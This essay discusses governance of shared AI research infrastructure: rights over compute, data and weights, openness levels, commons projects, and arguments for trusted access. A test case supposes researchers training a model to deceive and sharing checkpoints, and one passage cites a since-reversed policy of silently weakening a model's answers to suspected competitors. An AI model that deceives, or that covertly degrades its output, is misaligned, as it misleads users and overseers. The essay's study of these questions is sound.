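# Open infrastructure for AI research as a commons, and who holds the keys

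## What a shared AI research infrastructure consists of, and what it means to hold its keys

A shared AI research infrastructure is a pool of computing power, data, software, trained models and technical staff that several institutions build together and that researchers use under common rules. Astronomers share telescopes this way, and particle physicists share accelerators. Such sharing is rarer in AI. Frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, come from a handful of companies that own the machines and employ the people. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) proposes a research commons as an alternative. It would need computing power on the scale the leading companies use, access to state-of-the-art models, top researchers, operational support, and money from governments, philanthropists and firms. Konwinski argues that universities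 produced much of the science behind current systems but now have little access to them.

### The layers and their uses

Developers make a language model in stages. They first run a very large body of text, now often with images and sound, through a program that adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts the material well. In later, shorter stages, the model learns to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse some requests.

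All of this takes compute, which is specialised chips and time on them. Researchers use compute to train a model from scratch, to retrain an existing one, and to run a finished model many thousands of times to measure how it behaves. The Swiss project Apertus shows the whole arrangement on a modest scale. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead it with the supercomputing centre CSCS, whose Alps machine runs the training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that some comparison runs, done only to test a design choice, occupied 256 of the machine's nodes at once.

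*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of data, each of which supports a different study. Researchers can search the bulk text for hate speech and bias that the model may have absorbed. Smaller sets of worked examples show how the developer specialised the model, for dialogue or for writing code. Preference data, which rank possible answers against each other, show what the developer rewarded, and test sets let outsiders check the published scores. When a developer withholds its training data, nobody else can repeat the work. *Instella* (2025), a report on a small model with published training data, points out that outsiders also struggle to tell whether test questions slipped into the training text, which would inflate the scores, and that they cannot trace how the mix of data shapes later behaviour.

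Training code covers the programs that clean the data, train the model and score the result. Researchers can use it to rerun a stage with one change, for instance to learn which training choices make a model memorise its training data.

Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, depends on access to the weights. Developers also save copies of the model partway through training, called checkpoints. A researcher who finds some behaviour in the finished model can use these to see when it appeared. The research collective EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its 2023 Pythia suite. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with checkpoints from every major stage, from initial training on bulk text to the final reinforcement learning,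 in which the model learns from rewards for good answers.

Staff are the easiest layer to leave out of a plan. Apertus 1.5 credits a core team of 23 and more than 90 other contributors, across eight Swiss institutions, for their work on two models.

### Why the layers need different rules

If one group runs a job on a thousand chips for a week, no other group can use those chips that week, but copying a file of weights takes almost no resources and leaves the original intact. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (2009) sorts goods by subtractability, which is how far one person's use reduces what remains for others, and by how difficult it is to keep people out.

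Private goods, such as food or a company's own cluster, are easy to keep people from using, and one person's use leaves less for others. Use also leaves less of a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, but it is hard to keep people out. Public goods, such as weather forecasts and model weights that anyone can download, are hard to keep people from using, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. The same is true of use in the fourth kind, but the provider can easily exclude people. The economist James Buchanan named these club goods, and Ostrom calls them toll goods because public bodies supply many of them too. A theatre is an example. A closed model that a company serves to paying customers roughly fits as well, although each query leaves less chip time for others.

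Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, calls compute the most clearly rival layer, and also one that is easy to meter and to deny. On Ostrom's grid, that makes a cluster a private good, whoever paid for it. It starts to resemble a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, only when its owner has promised it to a whole community. A national centre that undertakes to serve every qualified researcher in the country still has the technical means to exclude people, but its promise makes doing so harder. Each group then gains by asking for more hours, which lengthens the queue for everyone.

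Copying a dataset leaves no less of it for others, but the labour needed to clean it, document it and defend its licences can run short.

When a company publishes its model's weights, it permanently turns them from a club good into a public good. Weights can also become public through a leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

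In the strict sense, a commons is a resource that a community shares under rules for its use and upkeep, which is different from any of these kinds of good. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, found people using the word for quite different ideas. The lawyer Lawrence Lessig used it for something that everyone may enjoy without anyone's permission. The biologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 predicted ruin for shared pastures, pictured a pasture "open to all", as if joint ownership meant having no rules. Many real pastures and fisheries had members and rules, and Ostrom drew eight design principles from those that lasted. A file that anyone can download is open access, and not a commons in the strict sense, if no community decides anything about it.

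### The keys as a bundle of rights

"Control" is too coarse a word for an infrastructure, because different people can hold different powers over it. In *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, Schlager and Ostrom (1992) distinguished five such powers, mainly with fisheries in mind. Each has a counterpart in AI.

| Right | Definition | In an AI research infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | To enter a defined physical property | An account on the cluster, or a login to a hosted model |
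| Withdrawal | To obtain the products of the resource | Using chip hours, collecting a model's answers, copying weights or checkpoints |
| Management | To regulate internal use and improve the resource | Dividing chip time among projects, ruling on which experiments may run, choosing what the next model trains on |
| Exclusion | To determine who has access, and how that right may pass to others | Vetting applicants, closing accounts |
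| Alienation | To sell or lease management or exclusion | Selling the cluster, or licensing another firm to host a model and set the terms for its users |

In AI infrastructure, these rights are the powers to admit users, allocate compute, see or copy weights, decide on release, and withdraw access. These powers are the keys, and a person or body with one or more of them is a key holder.

Rights of access and withdrawal let people act under rules that somebody else wrote, while rights of management, exclusion and alienation let them write the rules. Schlager and Ostrom name four positions based on these rights. An authorized user has access and withdrawal only, a claimant adds management, a proprietor adds exclusion, and an owner adds alienation, the right to sell. Alaska's salmon fishers may sell their permits, but they are authorized users because the legislature and a commission set the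 terms of the fishery. The members of a Turkish lagoon cooperative are proprietors because they hold exclusive rights to the fish and patrol the boundary against intruders, but cannot sell those powers.

A scientist who pays to query a closed model is in the same position as the Alaskan fisher. So is a scientist with entrusted access, where the key holder keeps the weights and lets only vetted parties use the model, under conditions. In a research commons whose members set its rules, the members would be proprietors.

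Publishing weights fits none of the five rights exactly. Selling a fishing ground transfers the power to exclude to the buyer, but publishing weights largely destroys that power, since everyone with a copy can manage that copy and nobody can take it away. Licences preserve some of it on paper, though courts have yet to test much of this. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Chinese firm Moonshot currently asks for a separate agreement from hosting businesses that pass a $20 million threshold with its Kimi K3 model, and that its competitor Zhipu requires a security review above $10 billion in the licence for GLM-5.3. Schlager and Ostrom call someone who uses a resource without any right to it a squatter. The holders of a fishing ground can chase a squatter off the water, but a developer has no comparable way to get a leaked file back.

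### Degrees of openness

Solaiman's gradient, which draws on releases from 2018 to 2022, has six levels.

1. Fully closed: only the developer can study the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
2. Staged release: the developer lets a system out in steps and studies the risks in between. The company OpenAI did this in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
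3. Hosted access: people use the model through a website or chat window and can do little beyond typing something in and reading what comes out.
4. Access through an API, an interface for other programs: researchers can query the model systematically and sometimes retrain it, while the provider tracks what they do and can limit it.
5. Downloadable: the weights are out, but the developer withholds other components, such as the training data.
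6. Fully open: anyone can obtain every component.

As a release becomes more open, outside research and audits become easier, and misuse becomes harder to control. In Solaiman's scheme, gating, or choosing who gets access, is a separate decision. Gating is unreliable for downloads because users can share their credentials or the files themselves.

Two of these levels matter most for a research commons. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer withholds. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate versions, so that others can repeat or change its training. In Lambert's survey of October 2026, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are available only through an API, while Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight families. Olmo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is fully open. Nemotron, from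 the chipmaker Nvidia, falls between open-weight and fully open because Nvidia has released much, but not all, of its training data.

A single dividing line does not fit every case, however. Apertus 1.5 comes with its data, code, recipes and checkpoints, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before they can download the weights, and Solaiman's definition of fully open rules out any restriction on access. Basdevant and colleagues therefore replaced the line with a grid. Its rows are the components, from chips through data, code and weights to the finished product, and its columns are documentation, safeguards and licensing. A developer can open each entry to a different degree. François and colleagues published a later version, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, in *Communications of the ACM*, and deliberately set no list of requirements that a system must meet to count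 as open. The grid is therefore good for describing systems, but it does not help in deciding what to release.

People who can download an open-weight model may still lack the hardware or skills to run it. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) therefore distinguishes availability from accessibility. Publishing weights makes the model available but does not change who controls the compute needed to run it.

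### A test case: training a model to deceive

Suppose a university group wants to find out how deception arises in a capable model. It plans to retrain a near-frontier model to deceive, compare checkpoints saved during the retraining, and publish them so that others can verify the result and test detection methods on them. Who holds the keys depends on which model the group starts from.

| Key | Closed model (Claude, GPT) | Open-weight model (Kimi K3) | Fully open model (Apertus 1.5) |
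|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and altering the weights | The company | Anyone, within the licence | Anyone who accepts the use policy |
| Original training data and earlier checkpoints | The company | Usually the company | Anyone for the data; anyone who accepts the use policy for the checkpoints |
| Chip time for retraining | The company, if it offers retraining at all | A cloud provider or computing centre | A cloud provider or computing centre |
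| Permission for this experiment | The company | Whoever supplies the chip time | Whoever supplies the chip time |
| Publishing the new checkpoints | The company | The group, within the licence, and a hosting site | The group and a hosting site |

With a closed model, one firm can stop the project at any row. Even a firm that lets customers retrain its model through an API normally keeps the resulting weights, so the group could not publish them.

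An open-weight model removes that obstacle, and whoever runs a large enough cluster then holds the decisive key. Without the developer's own checkpoints and data, however, the group can watch deception develop during its own retraining but cannot tell how far the original training had already predisposed the model to it. A fully open model would solve this problem, but Xu and colleagues concede that such models still trail open-weight ones in capability, so a finding might not carry over to systems near the frontier. In every case the group also needs engineers who can retrain a large model, and Konwinski says many of the best work inside the closed laboratories.

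A shared infrastructure could bring most of these keys together in one place. Somebody would then have to decide whether this group may use them, and whether it may share its checkpoints outside the infrastructure. Other scientists can hardly check a claim about how deception develops without the checkpoints, but the checkpoints are also working copies of a capable model built to deceive.

The 18 experts from companies, universities and civil society who signed Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, agreed that once a model's weights are published, anyone with enough skill and resources can use and alter it from then on, and that the harm can be irrevocable. The infrastructure's operators therefore cannot undo a decision to publish if it proves wrong. They could instead let vetted laboratories use the checkpoints on the infrastructure's own machines, and withdraw access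 if something went wrong. But whoever does the vetting can then delay, refuse or cut off the work of every group that depends on the infrastructure. Solaiman saw the same difficulty in gated releases, which make misuse harder but leave the decisions that concentrate power with the organisation that controls access.

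## The case for an open research commons

Andy Konwinski, the research commons' most prominent advocate, co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity. He is spending $100 million of his own money through the Laude Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded to support computer science research, according to *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026). On 30 June 2026 the institute brought researchers, executives and academics to San Francisco for a one-day working meeting called Open Frontier. Attendees repeatedly discussed how talent, compute and data were pooling inside a few closed laboratories, according to *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026). Konwinski wrote in his essay the next day that the participants had resolved to build a commons.

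### The argument

Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he understands why that makes central control look reasonable. But he complains that people who worry about misuse rarely count concentration as a danger too. He compares AI to railways, oil and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy and who gained from it. In the interview with Heath, he called a future in which two or three companies own the basic resource and everyone else rents it "feudalism with better branding". Even if concentration is a danger, the railway comparison doesn't show that a commons is the remedy. American governments mostly dealt with the power of railway and telephone companies by making them serve all customers on published terms, and left the tracks and lines in private hands.

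Konwinski calls many leaders of the closed laboratories thoughtful people, but says that good intentions "are not a governance system". His example is a policy, since reversed, under which Anthropic could silently weaken its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. He thinks the company's real fault was assuming that the decision was its to make. This argument is the strongest part of his case, because it holds even if nobody behaves badly. It also applies to every key holder, including whoever would run a commons.

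He reverses the usual safety argument. If AI could endanger the whole species, more of the best researchers should be studying the danger, and medicine and aviation became safer because skilled people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Fully open models have already made some of this work possible. Language models can treat equivalent facts inconsistently, and Yuan He, then at Oxford, and his colleagues used Olmo to trace this inconsistency to how often the names involved occur in the training text. In *Open by design* (2026), a progress report from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Yuan He credits Olmo's full openness. But aviation and medicine pair open criticism with tight control over who may act. Anyone can read a crash report, yet no airline may carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft. Both fields therefore support publishing findings more strongly than they support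 giving everyone a copy of the system being studied.

Konwinski also thinks that researchers should not have to choose between independence and relevance. Companies now pay far more than universities, have most of the compute, and publish less of what they learn. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by four leaders of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that Google DeepMind has stopped publishing technical details of its leading models and holds back papers for six months. It adds that universities lack the compute, the data and the mix of researchers and software engineers needed to train students for large-model work. Its remedy, which resembles Konwinski's, is a set of university research centres on several continents that share computing, data, models and professional staff. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that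 as professors and students leave for the laboratories, society may lose the expertise to govern what those laboratories build. That loss would matter even if the companies used their power well.

Konwinski concedes that a commons will not match the largest company budgets, and he puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. But he expects scarcity to push researchers towards designs and safety techniques that richer laboratories overlook. He also told Heath that an open community could own the benchmarks, the standard tests that influence what developers aim for. One of the 15 research teams with a Laude "Slingshot" grant built a benchmark that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned at the launch of Claude 4.

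How much a commons' lack of resources matters depends on what its models are for. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, argues that a model meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it equals the best available, while a model meant to approach the frontier loses value only gradually as its quality drops. Dial designed a large open model and offers this as a judgement, without measurements. If Dial is right, a commons can be useful even when its models are some way behind the best, provided that what researchers learn from those models also holds for stronger ones.

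### The early internet as a precedent

Konwinski's main historical evidence is the internet, which began as a research network built on open protocols, the shared rules for exchanging data between computers. He argues that telecommunications and computing companies had strong incentives to build something closed, and that the network stayed open because particular people chose to keep it open. He names Vint Cerf, who helped develop the protocols that let separate networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee, who designed the web so that anyone could build on it.

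Such choices mattered. The US Defense Department funded the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, and in January 1983 switched it to the protocols of Cerf and Robert Kahn. The National Science Foundation (NSF) later required the same protocols on its own network. In April 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory where Berners-Lee worked, put its web software in the public domain. Earlier that year the University of Minnesota had announced licence fees for some users of Gopher, a rival system, and Gopher soon faded. Public bodies made most of these decisions and paid for most of the work, which helps the case for public investment in AI.

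However, they opened only documents and some software. Anyone could copy a protocol for free, and a competent programmer could implement it on an ordinary computer. The networks had owners and admission rules. The ARPANET mainly served the Defense Department's contractors and sites, and the NSF barred most commercial traffic from its network until the early 1990s. In Ostrom's classification, the protocols were a public good and the connections were a toll good. The precedent therefore supports publishing AI code, data and methods, but gives little guidance on how to share a computing cluster that costs billions.

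The comparison also fails on misuse. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the internet, and administrators patched the software it had exploited. Developers of a powerful model cannot make such a repair once its weights are public. The weights of a capable model also supply some of the skill an attacker would otherwise need, whereas a protocol only carries messages.

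### LAION's petition for a CERN of AI

The idea of a large shared facility for open models is older than Konwinski's essay. In March 2023 LAION, a German nonprofit that compiled the image data used to train Stable Diffusion, launched a petition for an international, publicly funded supercomputing centre modelled on CERN, whose member states share the cost of its particle accelerators. LAION asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for a facility with at least 100,000 of the most advanced AI chips, which would train open-source models under the supervision of democratically elected institutions. A week earlier the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest systems, whereas LAION wanted the research to continue in public.

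The petition was more specific about danger than Konwinski's essay. Although it was an early plea for open models, it asked for the facility to include safety laboratories that most researchers could not enter. These would have graded security levels like those in biology, and recognised experts would do high-risk work there under democratic regulation and then share their results.

No government has built the single international centre devoted to open models that LAION asked for. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each and likened the plan to a CERN for AI. But the plan is a public-private partnership to serve companies as well as scientists.

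### Marin, OMAI and Trillium Labs

Existing projects are much smaller and rely on gifts and grants. Laude funds other people's research and does not run a shared machine. *Everything Is a Rollout* (Shaw and Marten, 2026) describes it as a nonprofit whose operating arm is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

Marin, which David Hall and the computer scientist Percy Liang began at Stanford in 2024, goes furthest in working in public. Under Marin's contributor guidelines, an experiment starts as a public post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The post sets out the proposed change, the model sizes, the measurements and a predicted result. The contributor then submits code, with a small trial and a dry run that shows reviewers the estimated cost of the full experiment. If the reviewers approve, the full experiment runs, with live charts that anyone can view, and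 the contributor adds the results to the original post. Because the prediction is already public, a contributor cannot quietly change the hypothesis to fit the outcome.

The method also preserves a record of failures. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how one researcher kept a model with 32 billion weights training through a summer. Its error rate kept jumping suddenly, and several repairs failed before he solved the problem by moving the half-trained model to a slightly different design. Near the end, the team found that a stored mathematics dataset had contaminated the training data, so they cleaned the data and repeated the last stage. Closed laboratories presumably have similar problems, but other researchers seldom hear about them and may repeat the same mistakes.

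Marin's latest model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for any one piece of text. Dial reports that its main training, on 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), ended on 5 November 2026 and used 768 Nvidia chips, less than a hundredth of the number in LAION's petition. The team had published a forecast of the model's performance, based on runs 300 times smaller. Marin is still catching up in the later stages of training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places its previous model nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and says that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public.

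Anyone who shares Marin's aims can try an idea, upload a dataset or enter a contest for the fastest training method, but it is harder to get a say in what the project trains at full scale. Open Athena, a nonprofit that the investor David Siegel and three others founded in 2024, employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, and the chips for the new model came from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) credits Dial with the model's design and training recipe, and Will Held with much of the data and the experiments that settled its mixture. Because they had a December deadline, Dial and his colleagues asked every week whether to launch or spend longer making the training code more efficient. They chose a fairly conventional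 design partly so that researchers could apply earlier published findings to it.

In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, an outside contributor to Marin has broad rights of access and withdrawal and can propose experiments, but a staff of ten holds the management rights over the large runs. A contributor who disagrees with the staff can copy everything and start again. This is a real check on the staff's power, but only if the contributor can get another 768 chips.

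The Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure for Science (OMAI) has more public money and a more conventional structure. In 2025 the NSF and Nvidia awarded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) $152 million to build it, including $77 million from Nvidia. Its cluster near Austin, Texas, began operating in May 2026 and is managed by a commercial cloud company. Ai2 justifies the spending with an estimate that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. The estimate comes from Ai2's own research and covers only some cases. A closed company keeps most of its exploratory work to itself. If Ai2 publishes the data, methods and checkpoints, other laboratories can avoid paying for the same experiments, though the saving depends on how many groups have enough compute to build on what it releases.

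Ai2 leads the project, with Noah Smith as principal investigator and partners at the Universities of Washington, New Mexico, New Hampshire and Hawaii at Hilo. They decide what to train under a cooperative agreement, a form of federal award that gives the NSF a continuing role. The Olmo team is asking scientific communities what they need. Researchers elsewhere can download the results, but Ai2 describes no way for them to apply for time on the cluster. OMAI is exposed to the competition for staff that worries Konwinski. GeekWire reported that in March 2026 Ai2 lost its chief executive and some of its top researchers to Microsoft.

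Trillium Labs, which dates from October 2026, is the newest of the three. Its executive director, Nathan Lambert, led the later stages of Olmo's training at Ai2 and wrote the survey of open models cited earlier. His newsletter, Interconnects, describes Trillium as a nonprofit working to build "the open science of frontier AI", and mentions no members or way to apply to join. Lambert and a board presumably decide what to train, since most nonprofits are run by a director and a board.

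Leaders of these projects also have commercial ties. The biography for Liang's talk *Marin* (Liang, 2026) notes that he co-founded Together AI, a company that sells access to open-weight models. Lambert discloses paid advisory work for two AI companies. Nvidia sells chips for training and running models, so it gains when more organisations do either. None of this discredits the work, but a commons that depends on one chipmaker and its chief executive's foundation has moved some of the concentrated control from the laboratories to the donors.

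### Recht's open corpus

Donors can supply chips more easily than the right to use data. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, addresses this problem in argmin's *Public Intelligence*. He welcomes a July 2026 letter in which technology executives backed open models, but he wants the United States to go beyond open weights and invest in models with open source code and an open corpus, meaning the full collection of training material. A consortium of companies could pay for the compute. He expects efficiency to improve rapidly because researchers who share code and data can immediately build on each other's work. He recalls that only Google could train good image-recognition models at first, but in under a year people could build them on a desktop computer. Richer laboratories can also adopt published efficiency improvements, however, so sharing them would make research cheaper without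 necessarily closing the gap between richer and poorer laboratories.

The companies trained their models on books, forums, public code and video transcripts, and they say American law permits this as fair use because training transforms the originals. Recht argues that if they are right, other developers may also train new models on the companies' outputs, and the wider community should have fair use of the same training material. The second claim is harder to defend in law, because a downloadable corpus would distribute the text of books, and a court could forbid that even if it accepted that training transforms them. Recht expects a long argument over copyright and over what society owes the people who made the material.

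Other supporters of open models make an economic case. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, joined a university-led forum in September 2026 in calling for more American open models. The initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) cites competition, local control and lower costs. A company could provide those benefits by publishing its models' weights, so they require open models but not a commons with rules of its own.

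### What would the commons withhold?

Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs", so he must think that some things should stay closed. He doesn't say in his essay which things, or who would decide. Base Labs, a company laboratory that also favours open models, gives a clearer answer. In its statement of principles, *A note from the lab*, it promises to "publish without exception". Under that policy nobody has to decide what to release, but it is the unconditional openness that Konwinski rejects.

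Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving laboratories an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, provided the models passed independent risk evaluations. A commons could require the same evaluations and withhold any model that failed. Somebody would still have to choose the evaluators and set the pass mark, and the evaluators would need access to the model before anyone else.

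A project run like Marin, which shares its work as it goes, would have difficulty withholding dangerous results in time. Its guidelines have reviewers examine code, trial results and cost, but include no step for judging whether a result is dangerous to publish. If researchers discovered a risk only after training, much of the material might already be public. To withhold anything, a commons would have to decide before the experiment began, or keep some experiments private from the start.

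Konwinski could reply that a commons with modest resources will trail the companies, so its releases will add little to what people can already download. That may be true of Marin today. But he wants researchers to work at the frontier, and this reply becomes weaker as a commons gets closer to it.

His premises conflict when applied to the deception experiment described earlier. His argument about finding errors favours publishing the group's checkpoints, but his worry about misuse favours sharing them only with vetted laboratories. If the commons restricts them, it becomes a gatekeeper, and its good intentions can't substitute for a system of governance any more than Anthropic's can.

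He criticized Anthropic for assuming a power nobody had given it. A commons could refuse requests without being open to the same criticism if its members had granted it that power, under published rules and with a right of appeal. On that reading, the proposal needs rules for refusing requests as much as it needs chips, and neither his essay nor the projects now running provide such rules.

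## The case for giving access only to trusted parties

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it planned to share its work with everyone. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, feared that a single person or company might control an AI far more powerful than anyone else's. An interviewer asked whether sharing would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs in their hands would stop the occasional bad actor. Days later, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander disputed this in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex.

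### Alexander's trade-off

Alexander imagines idealists in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They design a bomb that anyone can build from car engine parts and post the instructions to every household, but a small mistake in building it would destroy a hemisphere. This prevents a monopoly, but within a week such mistakes have destroyed both hemispheres.

He worried more about careless developers than malicious ones. In his model, Dr. Good tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, so he skips the tests and works faster. Dr. Good therefore needs a head start, which he might get if the best researchers join him. If he publishes his discoveries, he loses that head start, and the most careless developer then sets the pace for everyone.

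Alexander accepts that openness also protects people from a monopolist. He argues that which danger matters more depends on how AI develops. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, many roughly equal AIs will exist, and it makes sense to worry about who owns them. If AI is hard to control and goes very quickly from below human ability to far above it, which he calls a hard takeoff, wide ownership protects nobody. He considers monopoly the milder danger because governments can break companies up, and because Microsoft once looked unbeatable but lost ground to Apple and Google. But a government might not have time to break up a monopolist during a hard takeoff, and Alexander's only reply is that rule by one company would be less bad than extinction.

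His argument also works only if the careful developer is ahead. If Dr. Amoral is ahead, secrecy protects his lead and hides his shortcuts from people who could point them out.

In an early email that Willison (2024) reproduces, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If so, a careless reader of the published science would still lack the hardware to build it.

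Alexander has since moved some way towards this view. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he calls himself neutral on open-weight models. He explains that in 2015 he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could be their own frontier laboratory. People who download weights today can use a model but, in his view, cannot improve on it. He still expects criminals to misuse such models, but he thinks the first attacks will be small enough to survive and alarming enough to make governments act, so he would rather wait than spend political capital on a ban. He admits that waiting could fail with bioterrorism, because attempts are so rare that AI might become far more dangerous between one and the next.

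His change of mind applies more to open weights alone than to a research commons, which would also publish training data, code and checkpoints. Together, these come closer to the leaked recipe he feared in 2015, though a careless developer would still have to get the chips.

### Bostrom's separate answers for separate kinds of openness

The debate soon turned to which parts of AI research should be open. Krakovna (2016) asked this question in *Clopen AI* and found AI safety researchers divided. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the fullest answer in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which considered how openness would affect the final stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people.

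If every developer has the same algorithms and code, only differences in computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose that a method for controlling an AI system takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can accept the delay and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would lose it. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

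Bostrom also thinks outsiders can help make AI safer. Developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get constant feedback on what a system can do and much less on whether it is safe. Outsiders can correct this bias. They may also be more willing than the developer's own staff to work on safety, since that work benefits everyone but earns few people a profit.

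He therefore judges each kind of openness separately:

| What is open | Effect on racing | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Makes the race closer, which matters most near its end | Leaves the leader less time to pause or to accept a slower, safer system, but lets outsiders study the technology |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Little, unless they reveal much else | Clearly good |
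| Capabilities and forecasts | May intensify the race | Helps governments and the public to prepare and to supervise |
| Goals, plans and governance | Eases the race if rivals expect to share the gains | Builds trust and favours projects whose aims many people accept |

Whether to share science and code openly depends partly on timing. Whatever a developer publishes many years before the critical stage will probably have spread by then anyway, so a project could begin open and close later. But Bostrom points out that if a developer can stop being open whenever it likes, its openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

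He calls his conclusions tentative, and they rest on reasoning about a race that nobody had yet observed. They suggest that a commons should always publish its safety methods, its plans and how it makes decisions, but they give much weaker support to publishing everything needed to build a frontier model.

### Structured access

Outsiders cannot check a model's safety without access to it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a way for developers to let outsiders use a trained model without giving them its file, which they could copy.

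Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. Shevlane concludes that no amount of published information is enough for good uses but too little for bad ones.

Structured access works in four steps.

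1. The holder keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website or an API. They cannot remove its safeguards by retraining a copy. They could still train an imitation on its answers, so the holder may cap the number of queries.
2. The holder decides which functions each user gets. Under OpenAI's early rules for its GPT-3 models, customers could extract keywords from a passage but could not produce spam, and staff judged social media posts case by case. The holder can offer more to some users than to others, and can even let them retrain the model on its servers after approving the changes.
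3. The holder records how people use the model and compares this with what it allowed.
4. If a user breaks the rules, or a function proves dangerous, the holder narrows or withdraws access.

Whether researchers could learn enough at arm's length, for instance in the deception experiment described earlier, is a separate question.

Shevlane anticipates the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers. He answers that open release lets each person use a model freely but gives them no say over how others use it, and that people can make rules together about a technology only if some institution controls access to it. He adds that wide availability often helps those who already have power, since employees, for example, can't install AI surveillance software on their boss.

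This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that letting people download a model makes it democratic. But Shevlane accepts that the users of a closed model also have no say over its rules unless someone gives them one. He proposes that governments or independent bodies set the standards, and suggests a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may do what. He had in mind university laboratories that cannot afford to run such a service themselves, so the platform would be close to a research commons with controlled access.

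### Who gets in: Glasswing and Daybreak

Entrusted access has had its largest trial so far in cybersecurity, because the skill needed to find software flaws is useful for both repair and attack. Nolan (2026) reported that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of Claude Mythos, then its most capable model, which the company feared would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The partners used the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Access was by invitation only, according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted by WaveSpeed.

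In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements. Choosing parties by how much they have to protect is easier to do fairly than choosing them by how virtuous they are.

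Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Its case for Glasswing is therefore that defenders who get the model first can repair their software before attackers have anything as good. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, which is too many for any company to choose by invitation.

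OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and in April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company says it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to base access on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate more of the process over time.

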